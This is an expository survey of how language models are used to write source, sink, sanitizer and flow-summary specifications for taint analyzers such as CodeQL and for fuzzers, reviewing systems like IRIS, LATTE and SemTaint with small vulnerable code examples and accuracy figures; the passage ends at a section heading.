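# Language models as writers of security specifications for taint analyzers and fuzzers

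## What taint analyzers and fuzzers need to be told

Taint analysis and fuzzing are two automated ways to find security flaws in software. A taint analyzer examines a program without running it and looks for routes by which untrusted data could reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Both need a specification that states which data an attacker controls, which library functions are dangerous, and how functions should be called, because the program's own code usually does not supply these facts. People have mostly written specifications by hand, one library at a time, but there are far more libraries than people willing to do this. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been using large language models to write specifications.

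### A ten-line example

The Python program below runs a small web page that checks whether a computer is reachable. The library `textkit` is invented; its function `tidy` strips stray spaces and converts text to lower case.

```python
 1  import os, shlex
 2  from flask import Flask, request
 3  from textkit import tidy
 4  app = Flask(__name__)
 5  @app.route("/ping")
 6  def ping():
 7      host = tidy(request.args["host"])
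 8      os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)
 9      os.system("nslookup " + shlex.quote(host))
10      return "done"
```

Line 7 reads a host name from the visitor's request. Line 8 pastes it into a command and hands the result to the operating system's shell. A visitor who sends `example.com; reboot` therefore gets a second command run on the server, a flaw that goes by the name of command injection. Line 9 is safe. To report line 8 and leave line 9 alone, an analyzer needs four facts:

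- `request.args` is a **source**, a point where untrusted data enters the program.
- The argument of `os.system` is a **sink**, an operation that is dangerous if untrusted data reaches it.
- `shlex.quote` is a **sanitizer** for shell commands: it wraps the text so that the shell treats it as a single word. It would do nothing for a database query, so a sanitizer always belongs to a particular kind of sink.
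- Whatever goes into `tidy` comes out in its return value. This is a **flow summary**, a statement of which inputs of a function can influence which outputs. The analyzer needs one whenever it does not have the library's code to hand.

With these facts, the analyzer marks the value on line 7 as tainted, carries the mark through `tidy` into `host`, and raises an alert when the mark reaches `os.system` on line 8. It raises no alert on line 9 because `shlex.quote` removes the mark first.

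Each fact can go wrong in its own way.

| Error in the specification | In the example | First effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | No entry for `request.args` | Silence on line 8 |
| Missing sink | No entry for `os.system` | Silence on line 8 |
| Summary that omits a flow | No flow from the argument of `tidy` to its result | The trail ends on line 7; silence on line 8 |
| False sanitizer | `tidy` entered as a sanitizer | Silence on line 8 |
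| Missing sanitizer | `shlex.quote` entered as a function that merely passes text along | False alert on line 9 |
| Spurious sink | The argument of `tidy` entered as a sink | False alert on line 7 |
| Spurious source | The result of `tidy` entered as a source | Nothing new here; false alerts in programs that tidy their own fixed text |

Someone will eventually look at a false alert and can trace it to the bad entry, but a missing alert on line 8 looks exactly like a safe program. One error can also hide another. An engineer who notices the missing sink and adds it will still get no alert if the summary for `tidy` is missing too. And if `request.args` is missing from the sources but the result of `tidy` is wrongly listed as one, the analyzer correctly reports line 8 despite both errors. The number of real flaws an analyzer finds is therefore a rather poor measure of whether its specification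 is right.

### CodeQL

Most research on model-written taint specifications uses CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer. CodeQL turns a program into a relational database, which analysts search for flaws by writing queries in a dedicated language, QL. By default, version 2.25.6 runs 496 security queries covering 169 CWEs, which are catalogued classes of weakness such as path traversal (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.25.6 (2026-06-04)*, 2026).

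The queries are general, and most of the knowledge about particular libraries can sit apart from them in data files. GitHub calls the rows of these files "models", an unlucky word once language models start writing them; "entries" will do. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* gives this entry for a sink in Java's database library:

```
["java.sql", "Statement", True, "execute", "(String)", "",
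 "Argument[0]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The first five fields identify a method: its package, its class, whether the entry also covers overrides of the method in other classes, its name and its parameter types. The sixth stays empty. The next three give the dangerous position (the first argument), the kind of danger, and the origin of the entry, here a human author. A source entry looks much the same; the one for `getInputStream` on a network socket gives the return value as the position and `remote` as the kind.

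Summaries have one more field, because they need both an input and an output. Joining two Java strings with `concat` takes two entries, one for flow from the original string to the result and one for flow from the appended string to the result. If the second entry is missing, the analyzer stops tracking an attacker's text as soon as a program appends it to a harmless string. Neutral entries cover methods through which nothing flows, such as `Instant.now`.

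By default, CodeQL starts only from `remote` sources, so a correct entry for a file, command-line argument, environment variable or database read has no effect until a user enables that kind of source. Sanitizers used to be harder to add because customizing them meant writing queries. InfoQ's *GitHub Enhances CodeQL with Declarative Security Modeling for Faster, More Flexible Analysis* (2026) reports a 2026 update that lets users declare them as data as well.

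### Fuzzers, harnesses and input descriptions

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random (flips a bit, deletes a stretch, splices two together) and runs the program on each result. The compiler adds instructions that record which branches each run takes. When an input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it to change further. Over millions of runs, the saved inputs reach deeper parts of the program. Nobody has to list sources or sinks, because a crash or an illegal memory access is enough to show that something is wrong.

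But a fuzzer produces plain bytes, and a library function usually wants something more particular. The small program that turns the bytes into proper calls is the harness. Here is one in C for an imaginary library that reads configuration files:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    config *c = config_new();
    config_parse(c, data, size);
    config_free(c);
    return 0;
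}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with fresh bytes. Even this simple harness relies on several rules for calling the library: `config_new` must come before `config_parse`, the third argument must be the true length of the data, and the caller must free the object once at the end. These rules are as much a specification as a list of sinks is. A harness that skipped `config_new` and passed an empty pointer might crash at once, but the crash would not indicate a bug in the library.

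Some targets need a description of their inputs too. Random bytes almost never form a valid document in a format with a strict grammar, so the program rejects them early and the fuzzer tests little of its code. Operating system kernels are harder still, because programs use them through system calls that depend on each other. For example, reading a file requires the number returned by an earlier call to open it. A kernel fuzzer therefore works from descriptions of each call's arguments, their types, the constants they accept and the calls whose results they need. If a constant in the description is wrong, the kernel rejects the call and the code behind it goes untested, so the fuzzer reports no bugs there, just as a taint analyzer reports none for a source missing from its specification.

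### Four measures

Suppose a library has 50 methods that really are sinks, and a specification lists 40 methods, 30 of them correctly.

Suppose a list has 40 items, 30 of them correct, and it should have included 50 correct items. **Precision** is the share of listed items that are correct, which is 30 of 40, or 75%. **Recall** is the share of all correct items that the list contains, which is 30 of 50, or 60%. The **false discovery rate** is the share of listed items that are wrong, which is 10 of 40, or 25%, and it always equals one minus precision.

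Papers often call this last figure the false positive rate, but that term properly means the share of harmless methods that ended up on the list. If the library has 1,000 harmless methods, the false positive rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Because the same list can be reported as 25% or 1% wrong, it helps to check which division an author has done. Recall takes more work to measure than precision because somebody has to know about all 50 sinks, not just inspect the 40 entries on the list. In a real library, that can mean going through every method.

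A flow summary is **sound** if it includes every flow that can occur. If a function has three real flows, a summary that lists those three and two false ones is sound but has a precision of 60%. A summary that lists only two of the real flows has a precision of 100% but is unsound.

### Specifications before language models

Attempts to automate this work predate language models. *Merlin* (Livshits, Nori and colleagues, 2009) assumes that most programs are mostly safe, so most routes from a source to a sink pass through a sanitizer. It builds a graph of which methods pass data to which. Any method that returns text is a possible source, any that takes text and returns none is a possible sink, and any that does both is a possible sanitizer. Merlin then searches for the labels that make unsafe routes rare while using few sanitizers. If hundreds of programs sent `request.args` through `shlex.quote`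 on the way to `os.system`, an unlabeled `shlex.quote` would be an obvious candidate for a sanitizer. One constraint per route would require exponentially many constraints, so Merlin uses constraints on triples of methods instead, which reduces the number to the cube of the graph's size.

On ten business web applications, Merlin inferred 381 entries beyond the 111 that came with the analyzer. Livshits and colleagues confirmed 167 and rejected 87, a false discovery rate of about 23% (the paper calls it a false positive rate and gives 22%). They could not settle the other 127, even after consulting the analyzer's developers, so experts can disagree about whether something is a sink. The sanitizer entries were the least accurate, with 31 of 81 wrong. One was a method that only fetches an item from a collection, the sort of entry that hides real flaws. With only the confirmed entries added, the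 analyzer found 322 more vulnerabilities, 277 of them in a single customer support portal. This is evidence for the value of a checked specification, but nobody knows how the unchecked output would have performed.

Ten years later, Chibotaru, Bichsel and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Taint Specification Inference with Big Code*, did something similar for Python on a much larger scale. Their system, Seldon, turned the problem into a linear optimization that standard solvers handle quickly. From fewer than 300 hand-made labels, it learned almost 7,000 roles for library functions out of more than 210,000 candidates, at an estimated precision of 67%. An analyzer with these roles raised over 20,000 alerts in open-source projects, and 97% of the alerts depended on the learned roles. Because a third of those roles were probably wrong, the number of alerts is not a reliable measure of the number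 of flaws.

*InspectJS* (2021) used similarities between pieces of code and feedback from users to predict and rank specification entries for JavaScript, and a CodeQL engineer then reviewed the predictions. The ranking matters a great deal in this setup because it determines how many wrong predictions the engineer has to read for each right one.

### What language models seemed to offer

Statistical inference of this kind learns from how programs use a library, so it learns little about libraries that few programs call. Language models can also draw on the documentation, tutorials and usage examples in their training text, which cover a great many libraries, and on the meaning that programmers put into names. *Beware of the Unexpected* (Chow, Schäfer and Pradel, 2023) gives the example of a JavaScript function named `execaCommand` with a parameter named `command`. The names alone suggest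 that the parameter ends up in a system command.

Their other example shows the opposite. The date library `moment` has a function `locale`, which sets the language for printing dates and takes a parameter called `name`. In versions before 2.29.2, untrusted data in that parameter could let an attacker run code, which nothing in the names suggests. Chow and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to filter the candidate flows collected by an ordinary taint analysis. A learned filter picked out the flows that a developer would not expect from the names. In one variant, the filter was the language model Codex with ten examples in its prompt. The example is less encouraging for a model that writes specifications from names and documentation, because such a model is most likely to omit a dangerous function that nobody documented as dangerous. It could also mistake `tidy` in the ten-line program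 for a sanitizer because of its name.

*LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) presents IRIS, a system built around model-written sources and sinks for Java. GitHub had started similar work earlier on its own product.

### GitHub's drafts for CodeQL

GitHub's *CodeQL team uses AI to power vulnerability detection in code* (2023) reports that the team had spent six months using language models to label library functions as sources, sinks or functions that pass taint along. Staff had previously done this by hand for thousands of open-source packages. The team then ran queries with the new entries across widely used repositories and found a path traversal flaw in the build tool Gradle, CVE-2023-35947. The post gives no accuracy figure and describes no review of individual entries. The check it describes, running the queries on real code, can expose spurious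 entries through the false alerts they cause but is much less effective at finding missing ones.

CodeQL records how an entry was produced and whether a human verified it. According to GitHub's *Class Make::Public::Provenance*, the label `ai-manual` means AI produced the entry and a human verified it. An early change to GitHub's documentation for Java called generated entries "less trusted than manual models" and had the analyzer ignore `ai-generated` ones wherever it could examine the method's own source code.

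In a draft change from April 2026, a GitHub contributor used a language model to write sources and sinks for Apache Avro, a Java library for storing and exchanging data. Every entry was labeled `ai-generated`. One entry marked a method of `ObjectReader` as a sink for unsafe deserialization, a flaw that lets an attacker's data make a program create objects of the attacker's choosing. A reviewer pointed out that the class sits inside another class, so the entry needed the name `Json$ObjectReader`; under the wrong name, it would presumably match nothing. The reviewer also objected, citing output from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that the method was not a sink because it builds only simple values such as numbers, text and lists.

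The contributor asked what Gemini had been given, since the drafting tool did not supply the library's source code. Gemini had apparently found the code online. The contributor then read the reasoning of the drafting model, Opus 4.6. It had reached the same conclusion as Gemini and decided to leave the method out, but still reported the method as a sink. On repeated runs, Opus leaned strongly towards calling the method a sink. Its instructions were to include anything doubtful, and the contributor was unsure where the cutoff should be.

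A human checked this entry, and a second language model supplied much of the argument. The Avro entries shipped on June 4, 2026, in CodeQL 2.25.6. The release notes describe them as "LLM-generated" but do not list them individually, so it is unclear whether the disputed sink was kept. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 improves analysis accuracy and framework coverage* (2026) announced entries for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files. GitHub's release notes describe the sources and sinks among those entries as LLM-generated too.

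## IRIS: labeling sources and sinks in Java libraries

GitHub's announcements of model-written entries did not include accuracy figures. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) reports accuracy figures for a similar task in Java, along with counts of the vulnerabilities that the labels helped to find. The system takes a Java project and one class of vulnerability, uses a language model to label the library methods that are sources and sinks for that class, and passes the labels to CodeQL.

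Their main example is CVE-2021-41269, a code injection flaw in cron-utils, a library of about 13,000 lines that reads the text schedules telling a computer when to run a job. Simplified, the flawed method looks like this:

```java
public boolean isValid(String value, ConstraintValidatorContext context) {
    try {
        parser.parse(value);
        return true;
    } catch (IllegalArgumentException e) {
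        context.buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate(e.getMessage());
        return false;
    }
}
```

If `value` is not a valid schedule, `parse` throws an exception whose message includes the invalid text. The method passes that message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which formats the error and, though its name doesn't suggest it, evaluates any Java expression in the text. An attacker who submits an expression can therefore run commands on the server. To find the flaw, an analyzer needs a specification that lists `value` as a source and the argument of `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate` as a sink. CodeQL missed the flaw, and Li, Dutta and Naik attribute this to missing specification entries.

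### The four stages

IRIS first uses CodeQL to list every outside library method that the project calls, except those in testing libraries and the like. If a method returns a value, that value is a possible source. Its arguments are possible sinks, and so is the object it is called on, such as `file` in `file.delete()`. A library such as cron-utils gets its untrusted data from the programs that use it, so IRIS also collects the parameters of the project's own public methods as possible sources. There are too many of these to label, so IRIS keeps only those belonging to methods that the project's unit tests call directly. Some real sources therefore never reach the model. IRIS also misses sources when library methods write incoming data into a buffer supplied by the caller, because it looks for library sources only among return values.

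The model then labels the candidates. For library methods, each prompt describes the vulnerability class, gives three or four examples and lists a batch of 30 methods. The list includes each method's package, class, name and parameter types but not its code, so the model has to rely on names and what it learned in training. For path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, the examples in IRIS's documentation include `ZipEntry.getName`, which returns a file name from inside a Zip archive, as a source, and the constructor of `FileInputStream`, which opens a file, as a sink. IRIS sends the project's own methods in batches of 20, with a summary of the project's README file and any documentation, but no examples. From these, the model has to identify the methods that another program might call with malicious input from its users.

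The model may also label a library method as a "taint-propagator", one that passes taint along. Li, Dutta and Naik added this option mainly to stop the model from labeling such methods as sinks. They write that the later stages ignore these labels, but the query printed in their paper has a place for them, and they attribute some undetected vulnerabilities to missing propagator labels.

GPT-4 labeled 3.41% of the 230,042 candidates across 120 projects as sources and 3.45% as sinks, or nearly 8,000 of each. Li, Dutta and Naik counted 3,439 sink entries that occurred in only one project, which are the kind that a fixed list of popular libraries would tend to lack.

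In the third stage, IRIS builds a CodeQL query that uses the labels in place of CodeQL's own sources and sinks. It does not ask the model for sanitizers, on the grounds that they vary little for these vulnerability classes. The path traversal query stops tracking data at numbers and at the sanitizers CodeQL already knows. Li, Dutta and Naik also patched CodeQL to follow data from a `throw` statement to the `catch` block around it. The attacker's text in cron-utils takes this route, so correct labels alone would probably not have exposed the flaw. The paper's description of the CodeQL baseline does not mention the patch, so there is some doubt about how much of IRIS's advantage comes from the labels.

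On cron-utils, the query returned eight paths, which the model filtered in the fourth stage. For each path, the prompt contains the code within five lines of the source and of the sink, plus up to ten steps in between. IRIS favors function calls when it picks those steps, because a call may be a sanitizer. The model writes an explanation and then a verdict. If it rejects a path, it also states whether the source or the sink was wrong, and IRIS can then discard other paths with the same faulty source or sink. This saves queries, but a mistaken rejection can cause IRIS to discard real paths too. In cron-utils, GPT-4 rejected five paths and kept three, including the real one. Because the same model labels and filters, the misunderstanding that produced a bad label could also lead it to accept the resulting alert.

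### How accurate the labels were

Li, Dutta and Naik measured recall by checking how many of CodeQL's own entries the models reproduced. GPT-4 did best on sinks, with 87.11%. Recall on sources was generally lower. The researchers attribute this partly to CodeQL's list of sources, which they consider too broad. If so, the models were right to leave out some of the sources counted as missed.

CodeQL's list is a poor benchmark for sinks too, because it is incomplete and IRIS is meant to fill its gaps. Suppose a set of libraries has 100 real sinks and CodeQL lists 60. A model that finds 52 of those 60 and no others scores 87%, although it has found only 52% of the real sinks. A model that also finds 35 of the 40 unlisted sinks is more useful but gets the same score. CodeQL's entries are also public and mostly concern well-known libraries, so they are probably the easiest for a language model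 to get right.

To judge labels that weren't on CodeQL's list, the researchers checked a random sample of 960 by hand, 30 for each combination of model and vulnerability class. GPT-4's precision was above 70%, and the other models scored lower. GPT-4 accounted for only about 120 of the sampled labels, spread across four classes. If 70% of those were correct, sampling error would put its true precision between about 62% and 78%. The hand check also doesn't measure recall, because the researchers didn't check the candidates that the models had left unlabeled.

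### From labels to vulnerabilities

The researchers built a benchmark, CWE-Bench-Java, to test the labels in practice. They started with 1,065 published vulnerabilities and kept those with a known fix in Java code, a version they could still compile and a flaw they could confirm by hand. This left 120 vulnerabilities, in projects averaging 300,000 lines of code. Six of them are in versions of the same wiki program, JSPWiki, so the set is somewhat less varied than its size suggests.

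IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 of the 120 vulnerabilities, while CodeQL with its own specification found 27. The average false discovery rate was 84.82% for IRIS and 90.03% for CodeQL. With the small open model DeepSeekCoder 7B, IRIS found 52 vulnerabilities, but its false discovery rate was 95.40%. DeepSeekCoder labeled more methods as sources and sinks, which caught real flaws but also produced more false alerts.

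The false discovery rates depend on a strict scoring rule. A path counts as correct only if it passes through code that the developers changed to fix the known vulnerability. If IRIS finds a second, unreported vulnerability in the same project, it counts as a false alert, so Li, Dutta and Naik call their rate an upper bound. It is not strictly an upper bound, because a harmless path that happens to run through the repaired method counts as correct. The average also gives each project equal weight, regardless of how many alerts it produced.

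For a fairer estimate, the researchers inspected 50 random alerts from the GPT-4 run. They judged that 27 showed a potential attack surface, which gives a false discovery rate of 46%. A potential attack surface is a lower standard than a working attack, and with 50 alerts the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The actual false discovery rate for GPT-4 may well lie between 46% and 85%.

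The researchers also ran IRIS on current versions of 30 projects and found four previously unknown vulnerabilities among the alerts they inspected. One was in the data storage system Alluxio, where a user allowed to restore a database could supply a Zip file whose extraction wrote files outside the intended folder. GPT-4 had labeled the method `restoreFromCheckpoint` as a source. CodeQL had no entry for this method, so measuring recall against CodeQL's list would not count that label.

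### Why both ends have to be right

Li, Dutta and Naik swapped GPT-4's labels in and out to separate the effect of the sources from that of the sinks. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities found, and its top row shows the number in the benchmark. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a script in someone else's browser.

| Sources | Sinks | Path traversal (55) | Command injection (13) | Cross-site scripting (31) | Code injection (21) | All (120) |
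|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | CodeQL | 28 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 36 |
| CodeQL | GPT-4 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 31 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 55 |

GPT-4's sources alone add nine vulnerabilities, and its sinks alone lose three. Together they find 55, compared with the 33 expected if the two effects added up. The combination does better because a path can't end at a sink that is not on the list. For code injection, GPT-4's sources therefore make no difference with CodeQL's sinks, but with GPT-4's sinks they raise the number of vulnerabilities found from four to eight.

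Replacing CodeQL's sinks with GPT-4's cut the number of path traversal vulnerabilities found from 22 to 10. This drop is odder, because GPT-4 reproduced most of CodeQL's sinks. Li, Dutta and Naik do not explain it. One possible reason is that recall counts every sink equally while real vulnerabilities cluster around a few, so omitting a handful of sinks can mean missing many vulnerabilities.

Labeling errors also compound, because a true alert needs both a correct source and a correct sink. Suppose a model lists ten sources and ten sinks for a project, seven of each are correct, and data can flow from every source to every sink. CodeQL then reports 100 pairs, of which 7 × 7 = 49 have a correct source and a correct sink. So labels with a precision of 70% produce alerts with a precision of at most 49%, and the real figure will be lower because some of the 49 flows pass through a sanitizer.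 Each additional spurious sink adds ten false alerts, one for each source. For 90% of the pairs to have a correct source and sink, about 95% of the labels on each side would need to be right.

The same multiplication applies to omissions. If omissions are independent, a list with 87% of the real sinks and, say, 80% of the real sources contains both the source and the sink for only about 70% of the vulnerabilities.

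This arithmetic generously assumes that a wrong label attracts no more data than a correct one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, reran IRIS and found that it had labeled `Map.put` as a sink. Java programs call this method constantly to store values in a standard collection. One such label can produce more false alerts than dozens of wrong labels on rarely used methods.

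The filter is supposed to remove such alerts, and it did improve precision with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model. It made precision worse with smaller models, which were more likely to call a path vulnerable and also wrote the least precise labels.

### Newer models

Li, Dutta and Naik ran their GPT-4 queries in April and May 2024, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to IRIS's documentation, the benchmark has since grown to 213 vulnerabilities in 49 classes, and IRIS supports 11 classes after an update that its code repository dates to July 2025. But the posted results still come from the original version and leave out the added classes and projects. *Peer Pressure* (October 2026), a paper on training models to attack and defend code, still uses GPT-4's 55 of 120 as its published reference point. The old test has also become harder to rerun. *QLCoder*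 (2025) reports that only 112 of the 120 projects would still build, and that some IRIS queries ran out of memory because they contained so many sources and sinks.

The best evidence on a newer model comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues, who compared IRIS with CodeQL and two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on 105 of the original vulnerabilities, all from the same four classes. The agents search a project's files and run commands without a separate labeling stage. The table totals the results across the four classes.

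| Tool | Language model | Found (of 105) | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | None | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS | GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS | GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 nearly halved IRIS's warnings, but IRIS also found ten fewer vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 found 60 when it worked as a general agent. This suggests that IRIS's fixed procedure, in which the model labels methods mostly by name and CodeQL does the rest of the analysis, now limits what a strong model can find. But each configuration ran only once, and the models may have been trained on these public vulnerabilities. Li, Jiang and colleagues turned off internet search and found no sign in the logs that the agents relied on published descriptions, though a model could use memorized information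 without the logs showing it.

The newer model made a bigger difference on current software. On recent versions of 12 Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 raised 2,789 alerts, and 97.80% of those sampled were false. With GPT-5.4 it raised 268, of which 78.73% were false. CodeQL with its own entries had a similar false alert rate, about 77%, but only about 21 of its 91 alerts were real, compared with 57 for IRIS with GPT-5.4. All 57 were path traversals, and all 107 alerts that IRIS raised for the other three classes were false.

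Codex did most of this grading. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts across all the tools in the study and agreed with about 94% of them.

They also used Codex to sort the false alerts by cause. With GPT-4, wrong labels accounted for 1,640 of 1,870 false alerts, or 88%. With GPT-5.4, the share fell to 116 of 211, or 55%. The sorting rule favored this category because it put every alert with a wrong label there, whatever else was wrong with it, but the drop is still large. Overlooked sanitizers and similar safeguards caused 4% of the false alerts with GPT-4 and 21% with GPT-5.4. As the source and sink labels improve, the decision not to ask the model about sanitizers seems to matter more.

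Agents can still benefit from specifications. In a separate experiment on 50 memory leaks in C and C++ programs, Li, Jiang and colleagues gave several tools a correct list of the functions that allocate and release memory in each project. With the list, CodeQL found 28 leaks instead of 3, Codex found 45 instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. The list helped the agents less than it helped CodeQL, but even with it CodeQL missed 22 leaks.

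### LATTE and AdaTaint

A year before IRIS, Liu, Sun and colleagues tried model-written labels on compiled programs, without source code, in *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis* (2023). Their system, LATTE, uses the tool Ghidra to turn machine code back into something like C, then asks GPT-4 whether each outside function could be a sink or a source, and which argument matters. GPT-4 also inspects the resulting paths for vulnerabilities.

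LATTE's labels were 85% to 90% precise for sinks and 72% to 81% precise for sources, depending on the vulnerability class. This is better than GPT-4 did in IRIS, but the test was easier. The programs came from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws, and the whole suite required only 48 questions. Many of the functions were standard ones that any C programmer would recognize. GPT-4 still made basic mistakes. It sometimes labeled `recv`, which reads data from the network, as a sink. For `fscanf`, which reads formatted input, it identified the format string as the destination of the untrusted data, which actually goes into the arguments after it.

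LATTE's most impressive result comes from the software inside 49 routers and similar devices, where it raised 255 alerts. Liu and colleagues confirmed 222 of these, which corresponded to 119 distinct bugs, 37 of them new. But for this run they used only the sources and sinks they had already confirmed as correct on the Juliet programs. The false discovery rate of 13% is therefore evidence of how well the rest of the system works with a checked specification. It is unknown how LATTE would have done on real devices with GPT-4's unchecked labels.

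Lin (2025) describes AdaTaint, a more recent system for C and C++, in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*. AdaTaint asks the model about each function with several differently worded prompts, takes the majority answer, and checks the resulting paths against facts about the program. The procedure is sensible, but the evaluation is too poorly documented to show whether it works. Lin reports no accuracy for the labels themselves. Lin claims in the abstract an 11.2% gain in recall over baselines including CodeQL and Joern, another code analyzer, but the results table includes neither tool. In that table, AdaTaint's recall is only 4.1 percentage points higher than the plain analyzer's and 0.6 higher than IRIS's. Lin also gives scores for IRIS on C programs without explaining how a system built for Java analyzed them.

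## SemTaint: repairing missing links in JavaScript packages

IRIS gave CodeQL sources and sinks, and CodeQL searched for paths between them. This only works if CodeQL can identify the **call edges**, which link each place where a program calls a function to the function that runs. It often can't in JavaScript, where programs tend to choose functions at run time by looking them up by name or receiving them as arguments. If CodeQL can't identify a call edge and has no summary for the call, it stops tracking data there.

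*Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026) describes SemTaint, which uses language models to supply call edges and flow summaries as well as sources and sinks. The researchers first counted missing edges and summaries in 938 packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. CodeQL could confidently identify the function being called in only 40% of 2.85 million calls. Built-in summaries covered some of the rest, but half of all calls had neither an edge nor a summary.

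### Three gaps in a 320-line parser

Their main example is a cross-site scripting flaw in mrk.js, a small library that turns Markdown, a simple text format, into HTML. This heavily shortened version keeps the structure that matters:

```javascript
 1  function mrk(input) {
 2    const read = readerFor(input), tokens = [];
 3    for (const [name, fn] of Object.entries(mrk.patterns)) {
 4      let metadata;
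 5      if (fn({ read, meta: m => { metadata = m; } }))
 6        tokens.push({ name, metadata });
 7    }
 8    return tokens.map(t => mrk.htmlify[t.name](t)).join("");
 9  }
10  mrk.patterns.link = ({ read, meta }) => {
11    const { name, href } = parseLink(read);
12    meta({ name, href });
13    return true;
14  };
15  mrk.htmlify.link = ({ metadata }) =>
16    `<a href="${metadata.href.replace("javascript:", "")}">link</a>`;
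```

An attacker's text enters as `input` and ends up in the web address on line 16. The code there tries to remove `javascript:`, a prefix that makes a link run a script, but it misses `JavaScript:`.

CodeQL misses both the source and the sink in this path. The real package exports a function that returns `mrk`, and CodeQL treats the exported function's parameters as sources, but not `input`. Line 16 isn't on any list of sinks because it calls no well-known dangerous function. It only builds a string that a web page will later display.

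Adding both ends to the specification would still produce no alert, because CodeQL loses the data at three calls in between. On line 5, `fn` stands for whichever function the loop has reached, so CodeQL can't determine that `link` runs. On line 12, `link` passes the address to a callback, `meta`, instead of returning it. On line 8, the program uses the text in `t.name` to pick a function. CodeQL needs the edges for all three calls to complete the path.

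Even then, CodeQL missed the flaw because it limits how many nested properties it follows. It reported the flaw only after Ghebremichael and colleagues raised the limit from two to three.

### Choosing which calls to repair

Researchers had already used machine learning to predict call edges. *Call Me Maybe* (2025) presents Graphia, which uses a graph neural network to rank the functions that a JavaScript call might run. According to Ghebremichael and colleagues, Graphia must be trained separately for each package and doesn't pass its edges to a security analyzer. SemTaint uses general-purpose language models and passes the results to CodeQL.

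SemTaint uses three agents, each a language model that can search and read files over many steps before answering. The source and sink agent, which runs on GPT-5, receives a package and a description of one vulnerability class. Unlike the model in IRIS, it can read the code of the package and its libraries. It reports exact code locations, and SemTaint discards any that don't match an element of CodeQL's database. This check removes invented locations but not real locations with the wrong label.

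The call graph agent runs on the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Asking it about every unresolved call would be expensive, since the 162 packages in the main test had 94,909 of them. Ghebremichael and colleagues therefore consider only calls that might lie on a path from a source to a sink. An unresolved call qualifies if at least one of these holds:

- data from a source can reach the call;
- the result of the call can reach a sink.

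Requiring an unresolved call both to receive tainted data and to return a result that may reach a sink would be too strict. The called function might itself read untrusted text and return it, so the result may reach a sink even though nothing tainted went into the call. Or the function might contain the dangerous operation, in which case tainted data goes in and nothing needs to come out.

The rule cut the list to 10,184 calls. Ordinary CodeQL queries identified 4,989 of these as calls into other libraries, which left 5,195 for the agent, or about 32 per package.

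The agent works in rounds because one repair can expose the next gap. In mrk.js, it linked `fn` to ten possible functions, including `link`. CodeQL could then carry the taint into `link` and as far as the call to `meta`, so that call went on the list for the next round. Repairing it exposed the lookup on line 8. If the agent can't find convincing evidence for an edge, it leaves the call unresolved. This avoids false paths, but CodeQL then misses any real path through that call.

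SemTaint runs each agent three times and keeps every source, sink and internal call edge that any run proposed, which favors recall over precision.

### Assuming that libraries pass taint on

When an unresolved call leads into another library, SemTaint first gives it a provisional summary in which everything passed into the call flows to its result. CodeQL then runs its query, and the flow summary agent, also GPT-5, checks only the provisional summaries that appear in a reported path. In the main test, this reduced the number of summaries to check from 6,639 to 449.

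One of these checks concerned markdown-it-katex, a plugin that adds mathematical formulas to the Markdown library markdown-it. The example program passes a user's text to the library's `render` function and puts the result on a web page. The library makes ordinary text safe for HTML by default, but the plugin replaces some of the library's rules and returns the user's text unchanged when it fails to process a formula. The agent found this behavior and kept the alert. An agent that read only the library might have called `render` a sanitizer.

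This policy can catch summaries that include too much flow. If a library call sanitizes its input, the provisional summary causes a false alert, and the agent then checks the summary. Such a summary does no harm in a run where it causes no alert.

Only a reported path triggers a check, so missing flows go unchecked. The provisional summaries cover flow from a call's arguments to its result. If a library passes the data to a function the caller supplied, as `link` does with `meta`, SemTaint has no summary for that flow and CodeQL reports no path to check.

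The check can also make SemTaint miss vulnerabilities, because SemTaint deletes the alert when the agent wrongly decides that a call sanitizes its input. This error caused it to miss one of the ten vulnerabilities used to tune it. SemTaint takes a majority vote over three runs and treats an unclear verdict as "passes taint on", which should make such mistakes rarer. But the verdict is still a model's judgment about the code, whereas Amazon's checker, discussed later, provides a proof.

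SemTaint may also miss flows through calls that CodeQL's own summaries cover, since it doesn't re-examine those calls. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) had a language model make plausible maintenance edits to vulnerable JavaScript code while keeping the flaw. They confirmed 70 edits that stopped CodeQL from reporting the original flow. In 64 of these, CodeQL lost the flow inside a library function that it modeled only partially. SemTaint would presumably not repair most of these gaps.

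### What 106 out of 162 measures

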